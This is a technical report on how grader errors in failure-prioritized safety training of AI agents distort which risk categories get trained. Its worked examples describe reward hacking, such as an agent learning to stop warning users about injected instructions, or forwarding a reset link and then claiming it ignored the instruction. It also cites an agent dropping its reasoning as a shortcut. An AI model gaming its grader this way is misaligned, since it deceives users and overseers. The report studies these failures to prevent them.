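# How Failure-Prioritized Safety Training Amplifies Judge and Reward Bugs

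## How failure-prioritized safety training works and what its graders do

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as read email, run shell commands, edit files or move money. Safety training aims to make the agent refuse harmful requests, ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or message, and avoid causing accidents, while still doing the work people ask of it. Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many practice tasks, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make behavior that earns higher rewards more likely. In failure-prioritized safety training, developers also track how often the agent fails on each type of risk and give it the most practice on the types where it fails most often.

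Training produces too many attempts for people to count the failures by hand, so developers use a grader, a program or model that judges whether each attempt passes or fails. Its verdict sets the reward and also feeds the failure count used to choose later training tasks. If the grader wrongly fails good behavior on one type of risk, that type looks hard, and training can shift toward the tasks with the least reliable rewards.

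### The training loop

A scenario is one training task, which consists of a request, a set of tools, an environment in some starting state, and a rule for scoring the outcome. A risk category is a group of scenarios that share a type of harm or attack. For example, in one scenario from the "prompt injection" category, the user asks the agent to summarize unread mail, and one of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the user's password-reset link to a stranger.

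1. The sampler draws a batch of scenarios. Each risk category has a sampling share, the fraction of the batch (or of the weight in the update) that it receives.
2. The agent attempts each scenario several times, perhaps eight. The attempts, called runs or rollouts, differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
3. The grader marks each run as safe or as a failure, or gives it a score.
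4. The training code turns the verdict into a reward, often after mixing in a separate score for usefulness.
5. The optimizer updates the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning term for the agent's behavior as its weights fix it. Runs that earned more than their siblings become more likely.
6. The sampler recomputes each category's observed failure rate, the share of its runs that the grader marked as failures.
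7. The sampler converts those rates into new sampling shares, and the next cycle begins.

Everything up to the policy update is ordinary reinforcement learning. Recomputing the failure rates and shares makes the training failure-prioritized. No step has access to the true failure rate, the fraction of runs that fail by the standard the designers intended.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a good concrete case of the ordinary part. The laboratory had language models write small Python simulators of software environments, built 15,222 training tasks on them with 323 tools from 16 domains, and trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on eight runs per task. Some tasks are clean. Others hide an attack in the environment, and in a third group the user's own request is malicious. Rules inside the simulator produce a utility score U. The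 safety score S comes from a judge, itself a small language model that the laboratory had trained to read a whole run and say whether it was safe. A clean task pays U, a malicious request pays S, and an attack in the environment pays

$$R = 0.25\,U S + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U.$$

Suppose U and S are each 0 or 1. An agent earns 1 if it does the job and resists the attack, 0.5 if it does the job but falls for the attack, and 0.25 if it resists the attack but doesn't do the job. A wrong "unsafe" verdict on a perfect run therefore halves the reward. On a malicious request, the same mistake reduces the reward to 0, because the reward there depends only on the judge's score.

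The 4-billion-parameter version of the judge agreed with the reference labels on 92.2% of R-Judge, an existing benchmark of agent runs, but on only 72.4% of ATBench, the laboratory's own set of 1,000 audited runs, about half of them unsafe. Training against the judge still helped. Reinforcement learning alone cut the model's harm score on AgentHarm, a test of compliance with malicious requests, from 57.49% to 28.48%. Supervised fine-tuning on judge-filtered examples, followed by reinforcement learning, cut it to 18.04%. But on AgentSecurityBench, which covers attacks such as prompt injection and memory poisoning, adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 23.82% to 46.80%. A developer might well want to train more on the attack categories behind that increase. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes no such step. Its training groups each clean task with an injected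 version and a malicious request in a fixed triplet, so the mix stays the same whatever the agent gets wrong.

### Three kinds of grader

As in that case, a judge is a language model that reads a run and gives a verdict or a score, and its bugs are misreadings. In the mail scenario, the agent might finish by telling the user, "One message asked me to forward your reset link, and I did not." A judge that reacts to the phrase about forwarding the link but misses "I did not" returns "unsafe".

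A classifier assigns a text one of a few fixed labels. Guard models are classifiers made by fine-tuning language models to output such labels. Their errors tend to arise because the text they were trained on differs from the runs they have to label. *AgentDoG 1.5* tested two guard models, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and Llama-Guard-3-8B, as a last check on an agent's replies during attacks meant to make it leak hidden prompts, tool descriptions and workspace instructions. Without a guard, 109 of 260 final replies were unsafe, and the number was the same with either guard. A trainer who used one of these classifiers to grade that category would have seen next to no failures in it.

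An environment checker is code that inspects the final state or the list of tool calls and returns pass or fail. It doesn't misread what it inspects, but someone has to specify what it looks for. A checker for the mail scenario might search only the outbox for the reset link and miss an agent that posted the link to a shared document. It might also require a particular tool and fail an agent that reached the same safe result with another.

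Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, used all three kinds in one study of agent safety. Their reward is a checklist of yes-or-no criteria about tool choice, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness. Code checks every criterion except whether a reply counts as a refusal, which a judge model decides. For comparison, they trained the same agents with a guard classifier's verdict as the safety reward. On Qwen3-8B, the classifier reward lowered the average risk score over four benchmarks from 52.7% to 26.0%, and the checklist lowered it to 15.9%. The deterministic code can still be wrong for a given scenario because another language model, GPT-5.1, writes the criteria. If GPT-5.1 lists the wrong tool as required, the code will enforce that mistake on every run. Loye and colleagues also had to subtract 0.6 from the reward of any run with an empty reasoning trace, because an agent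 could otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety constraints.

### False fails, false passes and a clash of vocabulary

A grader gives a false fail when it marks acceptable behavior as a failure, as the judge did when it mistook a report of an attack for the attack itself. It gives a false pass when it marks a real failure as acceptable, as the guard models did when they let the leaks through. This report uses these terms because the research literature uses "false positive" for both errors.

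Attack studies and studies of verifiable rewards use "false positive" differently. In attack studies, a positive is a successful attack, so in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which examines language-model judges, a false positive is a harmless response that the judge scores as harmful. In studies of verifiable rewards, where a program checks a model's answer to a math or coding problem and rewards the model if the answer is right, a positive is a correct answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, define false positives as wrong answers that the verifier accepts and false negatives as right answers that it rejects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, uses the terms the same way.

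| What the grader does | Plain name | Attack studies | Verifiable-reward studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks acceptable behavior as a failure | False fail | False positive | False negative |
| Marks a real failure as acceptable | False pass | False negative | False positive |

Putting a "10% false-positive rate" from an audit of safety judges into a formula from the verifiable-reward literature swaps false positives with false negatives and gives the wrong direction for the effect.

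Both names also assume a standard for what counts as an error. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, but not an error if only the answer matters. Agent safety has the same ambiguity. An agent may obey the planted order and try to send the reset link, but the mail tool crashes. A "pass" is then a mistake if the designers care about attempts, but not if they care only about outcomes. They need to decide which matters before they measure any error rate.

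### What the update does with a verdict

The verdict reaches the model's weights through a quantity called the advantage. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) computes it by comparing each run with the other runs of the same scenario. Loye and colleagues train with this method, and *AgentDoG 1.5* with a relative of it called GSPO. If run j of scenario i earns reward $r_{i,j}$, and the n runs of that scenario have mean reward $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the advantage is

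$$A_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the run more likely in future, a negative one less likely.

Say eight runs of the mail scenario earn 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and six pass. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.58 and each fail gets −1.73. If seven pass, the single fail gets −2.65. If the grader failed that run by mistake, the update discourages a good run more strongly than it reinforces any of the other seven.

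If all eight runs get the same reward, whether they all passed or all failed, every $r_{i,j}$ equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the scenario contributes no reward gradient. (Some recipes add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and that term still acts.) *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the learning signal vanishes when the pass rate $p$ is 0 or 1, and that a lower bound on the signal follows $p(1-p)$, which peaks at one half. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that with pass-or-fail rewards the average absolute advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which also peaks at one half.

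### Why developers want such samplers

Prioritizing failures is appealing partly because it saves money. Agent runs are expensive, since each may involve many model and tool calls, and the agent learns nothing from a scenario it has already mastered. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes the common aim of adaptive samplers as raising the "effective ratio", the fraction of sampled prompts that contribute to the gradient, by predicting which prompts will be useful before using compute on them.

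Safety training protects unevenly, which is another reason to prioritize failures. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had gone through safety reinforcement learning. Robustness rose most for harassment and misinformation. For cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and illegal activities, attackers got more per unit of computing power from the safety-trained model than from the original. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with hateful prompts aimed at different minority groups and found that defense rates within a single model varied by up to 42% depending only on the group targeted. Giving the agent more practice where it fails is the obvious remedy, and it would be a good one if the measured failure rates were accurate.

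### Four rules for setting the shares

Let $f_k$ be the observed failure rate of risk category k and $q_k$ its sampling share. Most samplers in the literature use one of four rules, then rescale the shares to sum to one.

The proportional rule sets $q_k \propto f_k$. A category that fails twice as often gets twice the training.

The exponential rule sets $q_k \propto \exp(\eta F_k)$, where $F_k$ is the category's failure accumulated over past cycles and $\eta$ controls how sharply the sampler reacts. It comes from group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains for the worst-off group instead of the average. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of how text-to-image safety filters treat dialects, applies the rule in its usual form. Twelve groups start with equal weights, and every step multiplies each weight by $\exp(0.01 \times \text{loss})$ and rescales it. A small but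 steady difference in loss between groups therefore compounds.

The mid-range rule sets $q_k \propto f_k(1-f_k)$, which favors categories where the agent fails about half the time. *LearnAlign* (2025) argues for this weight because it equals the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, and because a model needs both some successes to imitate and some room to improve. But if half of a category's scenarios always pass and the other half always fail, $f_k$ is 0.5 and the weight is at its maximum, even though no scenario produces any gradient. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* avoids this problem by averaging the absolute advantage over a category's actual runs.

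The progress rule sets $q_k \propto \lvert f_k(t)-f_k(t-1)\rvert$, the size of the recent change. It is the oldest of these ideas in neural-network curricula. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues used a "teacher" algorithm to pick the tasks on which a "student" network was improving fastest, and those on which it was getting worse, to catch forgetting. The same year, *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) fed a measure of progress per unit of processing time into an exponential-weights algorithm, which shows that the rules can be combined. *PAC* (2026) applies progress signals to language models that learn several tasks at once.

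Invented numbers make the differences visible. Over five cycles the agent fails 80% of prompt-injection runs every time. Its failure rate on data leaks falls from 70% to 50% (70, 70, 60, 60, 50), and on malicious requests from 14% to 10% (14, 12, 12, 12, 10). With $\eta = 1$ the next cycle's shares are:

| Rule | Prompt injection | Data leaks | Malicious requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 57% | 36% | 7% |
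| Exponential | 69% | 28% | 2% |
| Mid-range | 32% | 50% | 18% |
| Progress | 0% | 83% | 17% |

Only the proportional and exponential rules are failure-prioritized in the strict sense that more failure always means more training. They train heavily on the category stuck at an 80% failure rate, while the progress rule drops it. Which approach is better depends on why the category is stuck, and one possible reason is that the grader is wrong.

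### Prompt-GDRO, a sampler for persistently hard groups

The fullest published example of the exponential rule in language-model reinforcement learning is Prompt-GDRO, a method applied to math problems in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, Tencent AI Lab, January 2026). It keeps a running estimate of each problem's pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct, and sorts problems by that estimate rather than by fixed categories, into bins of 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. A problem changes bins only when its estimate crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that noise does not move it back and forth.

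Each bin b then has a smoothed difficulty score, which moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way toward the bin's latest average loss $\bar\ell_t(b)$ at every step:

$$S_t(b) = (1-\beta)\,S_{t-1}(b) + \beta\,\bar\ell_t(b).$$

Using an average rather than a total avoids favoring bins merely because they hold many problems. The method limits the score to a range from −C to C and exponentiates it to get a weight $\omega_t(b) = \exp(\eta\,S_t(b))$. It then multiplies each problem's GRPO advantages by its bin's weight, up to a cap $\omega_{\max}$. This enlarges the update from problems in heavy bins without drawing more of them or adding runs. The paper also defines a sampling distribution that reserves a fraction $\gamma$ for equal shares, but the update as written uses the raw weights, so the score limit and the cap constrain it.

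Two details complicate the claim that this method favors hard problems. First, the score tracks the training loss rather than the failure rate. GRPO advantages average to zero within each problem, so until the model has moved away from the version that produced the runs, the reward part of the loss cancels, leaving only the penalty for drift from the starting model. Second, a problem with no correct run has zero advantages, and they stay at zero however heavily the problem is weighted. Late in training, the heaviest weights fell on problems with an estimated pass@8 between 0.6 and 0.9, well above the lowest bin.

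Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 14,100 math problems and compared the best checkpoint of each Prompt-GDRO run with plain GRPO. Pass@8 rose from 50.74% to 55.68% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 56.31% to 63.70% at 4 billion and from 62.04% to 67.60% at 8 billion. In a smaller trial on the MATH benchmark, plain GRPO solved 33.92% of the problems in the worst-performing group at the first attempt, group DRO over fixed classes solved 37.7%, and Prompt-GDRO solved 39.6%. The fixed-class version is the closest of these methods to weighting by risk category, but it was unstable, and its weight collapsed onto about 12 groups while Prompt-GDRO kept weight on about 24. Math answers are also easier to check than safety verdicts, so these gains are weak evidence of what the same pressure does under a worse grader.

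### How common the practice is in agent safety

Training on an agent's own failures is in use where safety matters. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that plans a car's path from a camera image. The model first drove through its training scenes, and a simulator replayed each planned path and flagged at-fault collisions and departures from the drivable area. For each flagged failure, the researchers searched a bank of human trajectories for the nearest path that was safe in the same scene, then trained the model to write a diagnosis followed by the correction. They next trained it with GRPO, using a reward that gives every unsafe path at most 1 and every safe path at least 2. The model's overall driving score on the NAVSIM benchmark rose from 87.7 to 88.6 after the corrections and to 91.7 after GRPO.

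The grader here is an environment checker that uses exact geometry, which makes it about as reliable as graders get. But NAVSIM's simulation selects the failures, vets the corrections, sets the reward and supplies the final score, so an error in it could affect all four without anyone noticing. This is a realistic concern, since Sun and colleagues report using a bug-fixed version of NAVSIM for their extended-metric results. They do not shift training between types of failure, however, so the last step of the feedback loop is missing.

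Work on language-model agents has the same gap. Loye and colleagues sort their harmful scenarios by risk category and train with GRPO, but on a fixed set of 2,353 scenarios, 2,000 of them harmful. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses failure experience to harden an agent against prompt injection. *Role-Agent* (2026), which is not about safety, has a language model search past failures for tasks that resemble the agent's current error pattern, then trains on those tasks again. *CART* (2026) adapts its effort to judged failures and compares each risk category's share of tests with its failure rate, but it tests models and does not train them. For safety training without agents, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) calls the potential of curricula "largely unexplored", and its own curriculum goes from easy examples to hard ones.

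The closest published method comes from robotics. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a separate network to predict a walking robot's task-specific safety cost under given conditions, and uses the predictions to set training priorities. It keeps that cost out of the robot's reward, so a faulty cost measure would misdirect training without also rewarding the wrong behavior. In the training loop for agents, the same verdict determines both the training priorities and the reward.

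No published agent-safety run appears to increase a risk category's share of training according to its observed failure rate. Whether AI companies do this internally is unknown, though it would not be surprising, since all the components have been published and the motive is clear. Evidence on what happens when the grader is wrong therefore has to come from related settings.

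## A calculation of how grader errors attract training

A simple calculation shows how strongly a faulty grader can pull training toward the category it grades. The only inputs are the agent's true failure rate and the grader's error rates in each category.

### The observed failure rate

For one risk category, let $f$ be the true failure rate and $o$ the observed failure rate, which is $f_k$ in the sampling rules. Let $a$ be the false-fail rate (the fraction of acceptable runs graded as failures) and $m$ the false-pass rate (the fraction of real failures graded as passes).

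A run enters the failure count if it is a real failure that the grader catches, which accounts for a fraction $f(1-m)$ of all runs, or if it is an acceptable run that the grader fails by mistake, which accounts for $(1-f)a$. Therefore

$$o = f(1-m) + (1-f)a = a + (1-a-m)f.$$

The second form is a straight line in $f$ that starts at $a$, when the agent never fails, and rises with slope $1-a-m$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of reinforcement learning with faulty verifiers, derives the same line for the pass rate.

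Training can lower $f$, but if $a$ stays fixed, lowering $f$ can't bring the observed rate below $a$. With $a = 0.30$ and $m = 0$, a true failure rate of 40% produces an observed rate of 58%, and a true rate of 2% produces 31.4%. True failures become 20 times rarer, but the observed rate falls by less than half. At the 2% true rate, about 94% of recorded failures are false.

### Ten categories, one faulty grader

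This example uses invented numbers and leaves out much that happens in real training. An agent trains on ten risk categories of equal size. Its true failure rate is the same in all of them and falls from 40% to 2%. Nine categories have perfect graders. The tenth category's grader wrongly fails 30% of acceptable runs and makes no other mistakes. The last two columns give the tenth category's sampling share under the proportional rule and the mid-range rule, which weights a category by $o(1-o)$.

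| True failure rate | Observed in the tenth category | Its share, proportional | Its share, mid-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58.0% | 13.9% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 44.0% | 19.6% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 29.1% | 22.3% |
| 5% | 33.5% | 42.7% | 34.3% |
| 2% | 31.4% | 63.6% | 55.0% |

An equal split would give every category 10%. Early in training, the tenth category's share is 13.9%, which looks like ordinary variation, so the bug is hard to spot. By the end, the tenth category gets almost two thirds of the training under the proportional rule, and each of the others gets about 4%. The grader stayed the same, but as the agent improved, its real failures became rarer while the false fails remained.

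A milder bug has the same effect later in training, because smaller grader errors matter more as true failures become rarer. With $a = 0.05$, the tenth category's share is 28% when the true failure rate reaches 2%, and it passes one half when that rate drops below about 0.6%.

The mid-range rule, which exists to avoid tasks that the agent always fails, helps at the start, when 58% and 40% are about equally far from one half. But a 30% false-fail rate makes a mastered category look partly learned, and the rule is designed to select partly learned categories. Under the progress rule, a given improvement in the tenth category registers at 70% of its true size, because the observed rate has slope $1-a-m$. The category therefore gets about 7% of the training, slightly less than an equal share.

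Under the exponential rule, the result also depends on how long the gap lasts. Hold the observed rates at 31.4% and 2%, start from equal weights, and multiply each weight by $\exp(0.1 \times o)$ at every update. The tenth category gains on each of the others by a factor of $\exp(0.0294)$, or about 3%, per update. After 100 updates its weight is 18.9 times as large as any other, and its share is

$$\frac{18.9}{18.9 + 9} \approx 67.8\%.$$

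After 200 updates the share is 97.5%. It passes one half at about update 75.

This compounding comes from adding up failures over all of training. Prompt-GDRO, the sampler that Panaganti and colleagues built for math problems, exponentiates a moving average instead. The method actually tracks a training loss, but if its average settled at these two failure rates and the sharpness $\eta$ were 1, the tenth category would weigh only $\exp(0.294) = 1.34$ times as much as each of the others. Its share would stay near 13% however long training ran. A sharpness of 10 would bring it back to 67.8%.

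Panaganti and colleagues also prove that exponential weights correspond to minimizing a smoothed version of the worst group's loss. This is a sensible goal when the losses reflect real failures. With a faulty grader, the worst group's observed failure rate can't fall below $a$, so the sampler keeps favoring that group even when real improvement can no longer lower the rate.

### Broken scenarios within a category

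Often only some of a category's scenarios are broken. A checker might, for instance, require a tool that the environment no longer provides. Suppose 5% of scenarios are broken and fail every run, while healthy scenarios fail a fraction $h$ of the time. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a recorded failure came from a broken scenario:

$$P(\text{broken} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95\,h}.$$

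Broken scenarios account for 11.6% of failures when healthy ones fail 40% of the time, 51.3% when healthy ones fail 5% of the time, and 84.0% when healthy ones fail 1% of the time. A developer who builds the next batch by replaying failed scenarios would therefore fill most of it with broken scenarios once the agent is good at the healthy ones. Even if only 1% of scenarios are broken, they produce half of all failures when healthy scenarios fail 1% of the time.

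Reading failures at the start of training is misleading for the same reason. A sample of 100 failures taken when $h$ is 40% would contain about 12 from broken scenarios. A team could reasonably decide that this is tolerable, but the same scenarios, if left in place, later supply most of the failures.

### Starvation through false passes

False passes reduce a category's share of training. If the agent truly fails 40% of the time in one category and the grader misses 90% of those failures, with no false fails, the observed failure rate is $0.4 \times 0.1 = 4\%$. If nine other categories also have a true failure rate of 40% but accurate graders, the proportional rule gives this category 1.1% of the training, about a ninth of an equal share. The exponential rule, at the same rate of 0.1 and with failure rates held fixed, gives it 0.3% after 100 updates.

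The proportional rule partly corrects itself. Once the other nine categories have improved to 4%, the neglected one gets an equal share, and when they reach 2% it gets 18%. The cumulative exponential rule recovers much more slowly because earlier updates have lowered the neglected category's weight. With the others at 2%, that category would need about 1,800 more updates to return to an equal weight.

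Training may well have stopped by then. A developer who sees a 4% failure rate has no obvious reason to continue, although the agent still does the wrong thing in four runs out of ten. More sampling would also help less than it should, since the reward detects only one real failure in ten. Missing real failures seems the more dangerous of the two errors, because a false fail at least draws attention to the category with the bad grader, and someone may eventually look at it.

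### What the extra training does to the agent

How harmful the extra sampling is depends on the kind of grader error that caused it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, once the true outcome is fixed, it does not depend on the task or the response, and systematic if it does. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

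When a checker fails every run of a scenario, GRPO gets no reward gradient from that scenario, and the compute used on it is wasted. Egashira and colleagues note that training on a domain whose answers the verifier always rejects can at best plateau. In the ten-category example, the 30% false-fail rate could come from 30% of the tenth category's scenarios failing every run. With that category taking up 63.6% of training, the model would learn nothing from 19% of all training.

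A mixed reward can still provide a gradient when the judge is broken. If the judge always returns a safety score of 0, the *AgentDoG 1.5* reward for attacks hidden in the environment reduces to half the utility score. Runs still differ in usefulness, so training rewards the agent for finishing the job whether or not it fell for the attack. A failure-prioritized sampler would add more of this training because the category looks unsafe.

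**Random errors.** Here the training signal shrinks by a factor that follows from the error rates. Give a run reward 1 if the grader passes it and 0 if not. An acceptable run earns $1-a$ on average, and a real failure earns $m$. The average over all runs of the scenario is one minus the observed failure rate, or

$$1 - o = 1 - a - Jf, \qquad J = 1 - a - m.$$

Subtracting this average, as GRPO does, gives the expected advantage of each kind of run before any division by the standard deviation:

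$$\text{acceptable: } (1-a) - (1-a-Jf) = Jf,$$

$$\text{failure: } m - (1-a-Jf) = -J(1-f).$$

With a perfect grader, $J = 1$ and the two values are $f$ and $-(1-f)$, so random errors multiply both values by $J$. Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index, and it is also the slope of the observed failure rate. In the tenth category, $J$ is 0.7.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. False fails make the rewards more variable, so this division shrinks the signal further. When the true failure rate is 2%, the formula for very large groups of runs puts the tenth category's signal at 21% of what a perfect grader would give. For groups of eight, an exact calculation gives 53%. The loss is smaller for groups of eight because, even with a perfect grader, about 85% of them would consist of eight passes and carry no gradient.

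Rad and colleagues turn the derivation into an equation for how the true failure rate on one task changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of good response and one kind of bad, it is

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\bigl[f(1-f)\bigr]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward. If $J$ is positive, failures die out, and noise mostly changes how long that takes. At $J = 0.5$, training needs roughly twice as many steps. If $J$ is zero there is no systematic change, and if $J$ is negative failures take over. Their coding experiments changed direction near the predicted point. A penalty for drifting from the original model alters the picture, because training then settles at a failure rate that itself depends on $J$.

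With random errors and a positive $J$, the tenth category loses little from the bug, because it gets a weaker signal per run but more than six times its equal share of runs. The harm falls on the other nine categories, which lose those runs. The sampler also sends the most training to the tenth category when the agent has little left to learn there. The extra runs then help little, because the factor $[f(1-f)]^2$ in the equation, where $f$ is the true failure rate, shrinks 150-fold as $f$ falls from 40% to 2%.

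$J$ is negative when $a + m$ exceeds 1, which means the grader is more likely to flag a safe response than a real failure. The observed failure rate then falls as $f$ rises. As the agent gets worse in a category, the category appears to improve, and the sampler gradually draws from it less often.

**Errors that depend on the response** can teach a model to satisfy the grader. Suppose all eight runs in the mail scenario summarize the mail and ignore the planted instruction to forward the reset link. Three also warn the user about the instruction, and the judge mistakes the warning for compliance. The mean reward is 0.625, so each of the five runs without a warning gets an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three with a warning gets −1.29. The update therefore teaches the agent not to tell the user about attacks, even though every run was safe.

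As warnings become rarer, the false-fail rate and the observed failure rate fall, so the sampler moves training to other categories. On a chart of failure rates, this would look like a hard category that improved with extra practice. The runaway share in the ten-category example therefore requires false fails that the agent can't avoid. If the agent can avoid them, as it does here by giving fewer warnings, the extra training is temporary but the habit remains.

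A false pass that the agent can trigger works similarly. If the judge passes any run in which the agent's final message says it ignored the instruction, the agent can forward the link and then deny it. As the agent learns to do this, the false-pass rate climbs toward 1 and the observed failure rate falls toward 0. By then the sampler has given the agent many extra attempts to find the trick, and it stops giving them once the trick works.

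*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares random grader errors with errors that depend on the response, testing both by training a small model on grade-school math. With an exact grader, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 44.4%. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random did not measurably reduce final accuracy. With a grader that checked only the answer's format, accuracy ended at 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in the other, even though 97% of answers had the right format.

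### How far the assumptions hold

The ten-category example assumes that the failure rate falls equally in every category, although some get far more training than others. A less generous assumption is that each unit of practice removes a fixed fraction of a category's remaining failures. Under the proportional rule, the nine healthy categories then need about 40% more total training than they would with equal shares to cut their failure rate from 40% to 2%, and about 70% more to reach 1%. They keep improving because their own failures still attract some of the training, but each halving of the failure rate takes longer than the one before. With equal shares, every halving would take the same time.

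Error rates also change during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one verifier, which works without a reference answer, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. In the notation here, $m$ rose from 0.32 to 0.83. With a true failure rate of 40% and no false fails, that change alone would lower the observed failure rate from 27% to 7%. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. These measurements come from outside reinforcement learning. If safety graders behave like this verifier, a category could easily be hard for the agent and also have a high false-fail rate, and the formula would add the false fails to the true failures.

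Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tracked how something close to $m$ changed as they trained two chat models against a commercial safety judge. They measured the harmful responses that the judge confidently passed, both as a share of all harmful responses (roughly $m$) and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts (roughly $fm$). When the reward was the judge's probability that a response was harmless, the models became safer and these passed responses became rarer in all 11 runs, but they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful responses in most. When the reward was a yes-or-no verdict instead, the passed responses became more common in both runs. A second guard model, rather than people, decided which responses counted as harmful. A rising $m$ makes the observed failure rate fall faster than the true one, so a sampler would abandon such a category too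 early.

Treating the graders as independent overstates how much training a grader's errors attract, because real systems often use a single judge for many categories, and a judge that is too strict in one is probably somewhat strict in the others. If all ten categories had a 30% false-fail rate, the observed rates would rise together and each category would still get 10% of the training. With $a = 0.30$ in the tenth category and 0.05 in the rest, the tenth gets 34% of the training when true failure is 2%, instead of 64%. Misallocation depends on differences in grader error between categories, so a judge with a low average error rate can cause more of it than a judge with a high one.

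Errors on different runs of the same scenario may not be independent either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tests this on 24,998 groups of eight real runs, and notes that earlier models of verifier noise assumed independence. *Checking the Checkers* cites an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for verifier failures within groups of eight. A value of 0 means that runs of the same problem are no more alike than runs of different problems, and 1 means that they always agree. Shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. If the correlation is strong, a 30% false-fail rate would act less like random noise and more like a set of scenarios that always fail, which produce no gradient and waste the budget.

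The example also assumes that practice in one category does nothing for the others. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) provides some evidence against this from supervised fine-tuning. With 150 safety examples in the training data, a selection covering many categories of harm lowered a harmfulness score to 1.32, compared with 1.48 for a random selection and 2.37 with no safety examples. Its advantage over random selection shrank to 0.04 with 1,000 examples. The paper interprets the results to mean that broad coverage helps a model handle harmful requests it has not seen before. If so, the nine starved categories might gain something from training in the tenth, but concentrating training there would also remove the breadth that helps lessons carry over. Bad lessons could carry over too. An agent that has learned from one judge to keep quiet about attacks in email might do the same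 with attacks in web pages.

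## Supervised-learning experiments that favor hard examples when labels are wrong

Researchers have tested part of this calculation in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples paired with answers, called labels. The loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the label, takes the place of the failure rate, and a wrong label takes the place of a wrong verdict. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and use image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Their advantage over agent training is that the researchers usually add the errors themselves and know where they are.

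### Selective Backprop on corrupted images

Selective Backprop, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2019, saves computing time by skipping examples that the model already handles well. It computes an example's loss L, finds the fraction of recent losses that are lower (written CDF(L)), and trains on the example with probability

$$P = \mathrm{CDF}(L)^{\beta}.$$

With β = 1, an example at the 90th percentile of loss has a 90% chance of selection and a median example has a 50% chance. With β = 2, the chances are 81% and 25%. On average the method trains on 1/(β+1) of the examples, which is half at β = 1 and a third at β = 2. Jiang and colleagues reported that the method reached target error rates up to 3.5 times as fast as ordinary training.

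Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, tested whether this gain survives bad data. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and corrupted a quarter or half of them. Depending on the run, they replaced the labels with random ones, scrambled the pixels, or replaced the images with random noise. A random label can match the original by chance, so "50% random labels" means that about 45% are wrong. The test images stayed clean. The table gives the best test error in percent, averaged over five runs.

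| Training method | Clean data | 25% random labels | 50% random labels | 50% scrambled pixels | 50% noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.28 | 8.53 | 13.27 | 6.88 | 6.72 |
| Selective Backprop, keeping half | 4.26 | 9.03 | 14.66 | 7.71 | 8.47 |
| Selective Backprop, keeping a third | 4.39 | 12.28 | 33.73 | 9.95 | 17.92 |
| Variance reduction, keeping at least a third | 4.81 | 8.65 | 13.20 | 6.95 | 6.89 |

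On clean data, skipping two thirds of the images raised the error by about a tenth of a percentage point. With 50% random labels, the same setting raised the error from 13.27% to 33.73%. The milder setting raised it only to 14.66%, so the increase depends heavily on how strongly the sampler favors high-loss images, as it did with the exponential rule in the ten-category example.

Hu and colleagues also counted how many corrupted images the samplers picked. When a quarter of the training set was corrupt, corrupted images made up more than a quarter of the selected batches for all three kinds of corruption. This was also true of the variance-reduction sampler in the last row, which draws examples in proportion to their loss, but only on steps where it estimates that doing so will reduce gradient noise. That sampler lost almost no accuracy at 50% corruption. Hu and colleagues believe it had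 turned off prioritization on most steps, which fits with its no longer speeding up training.

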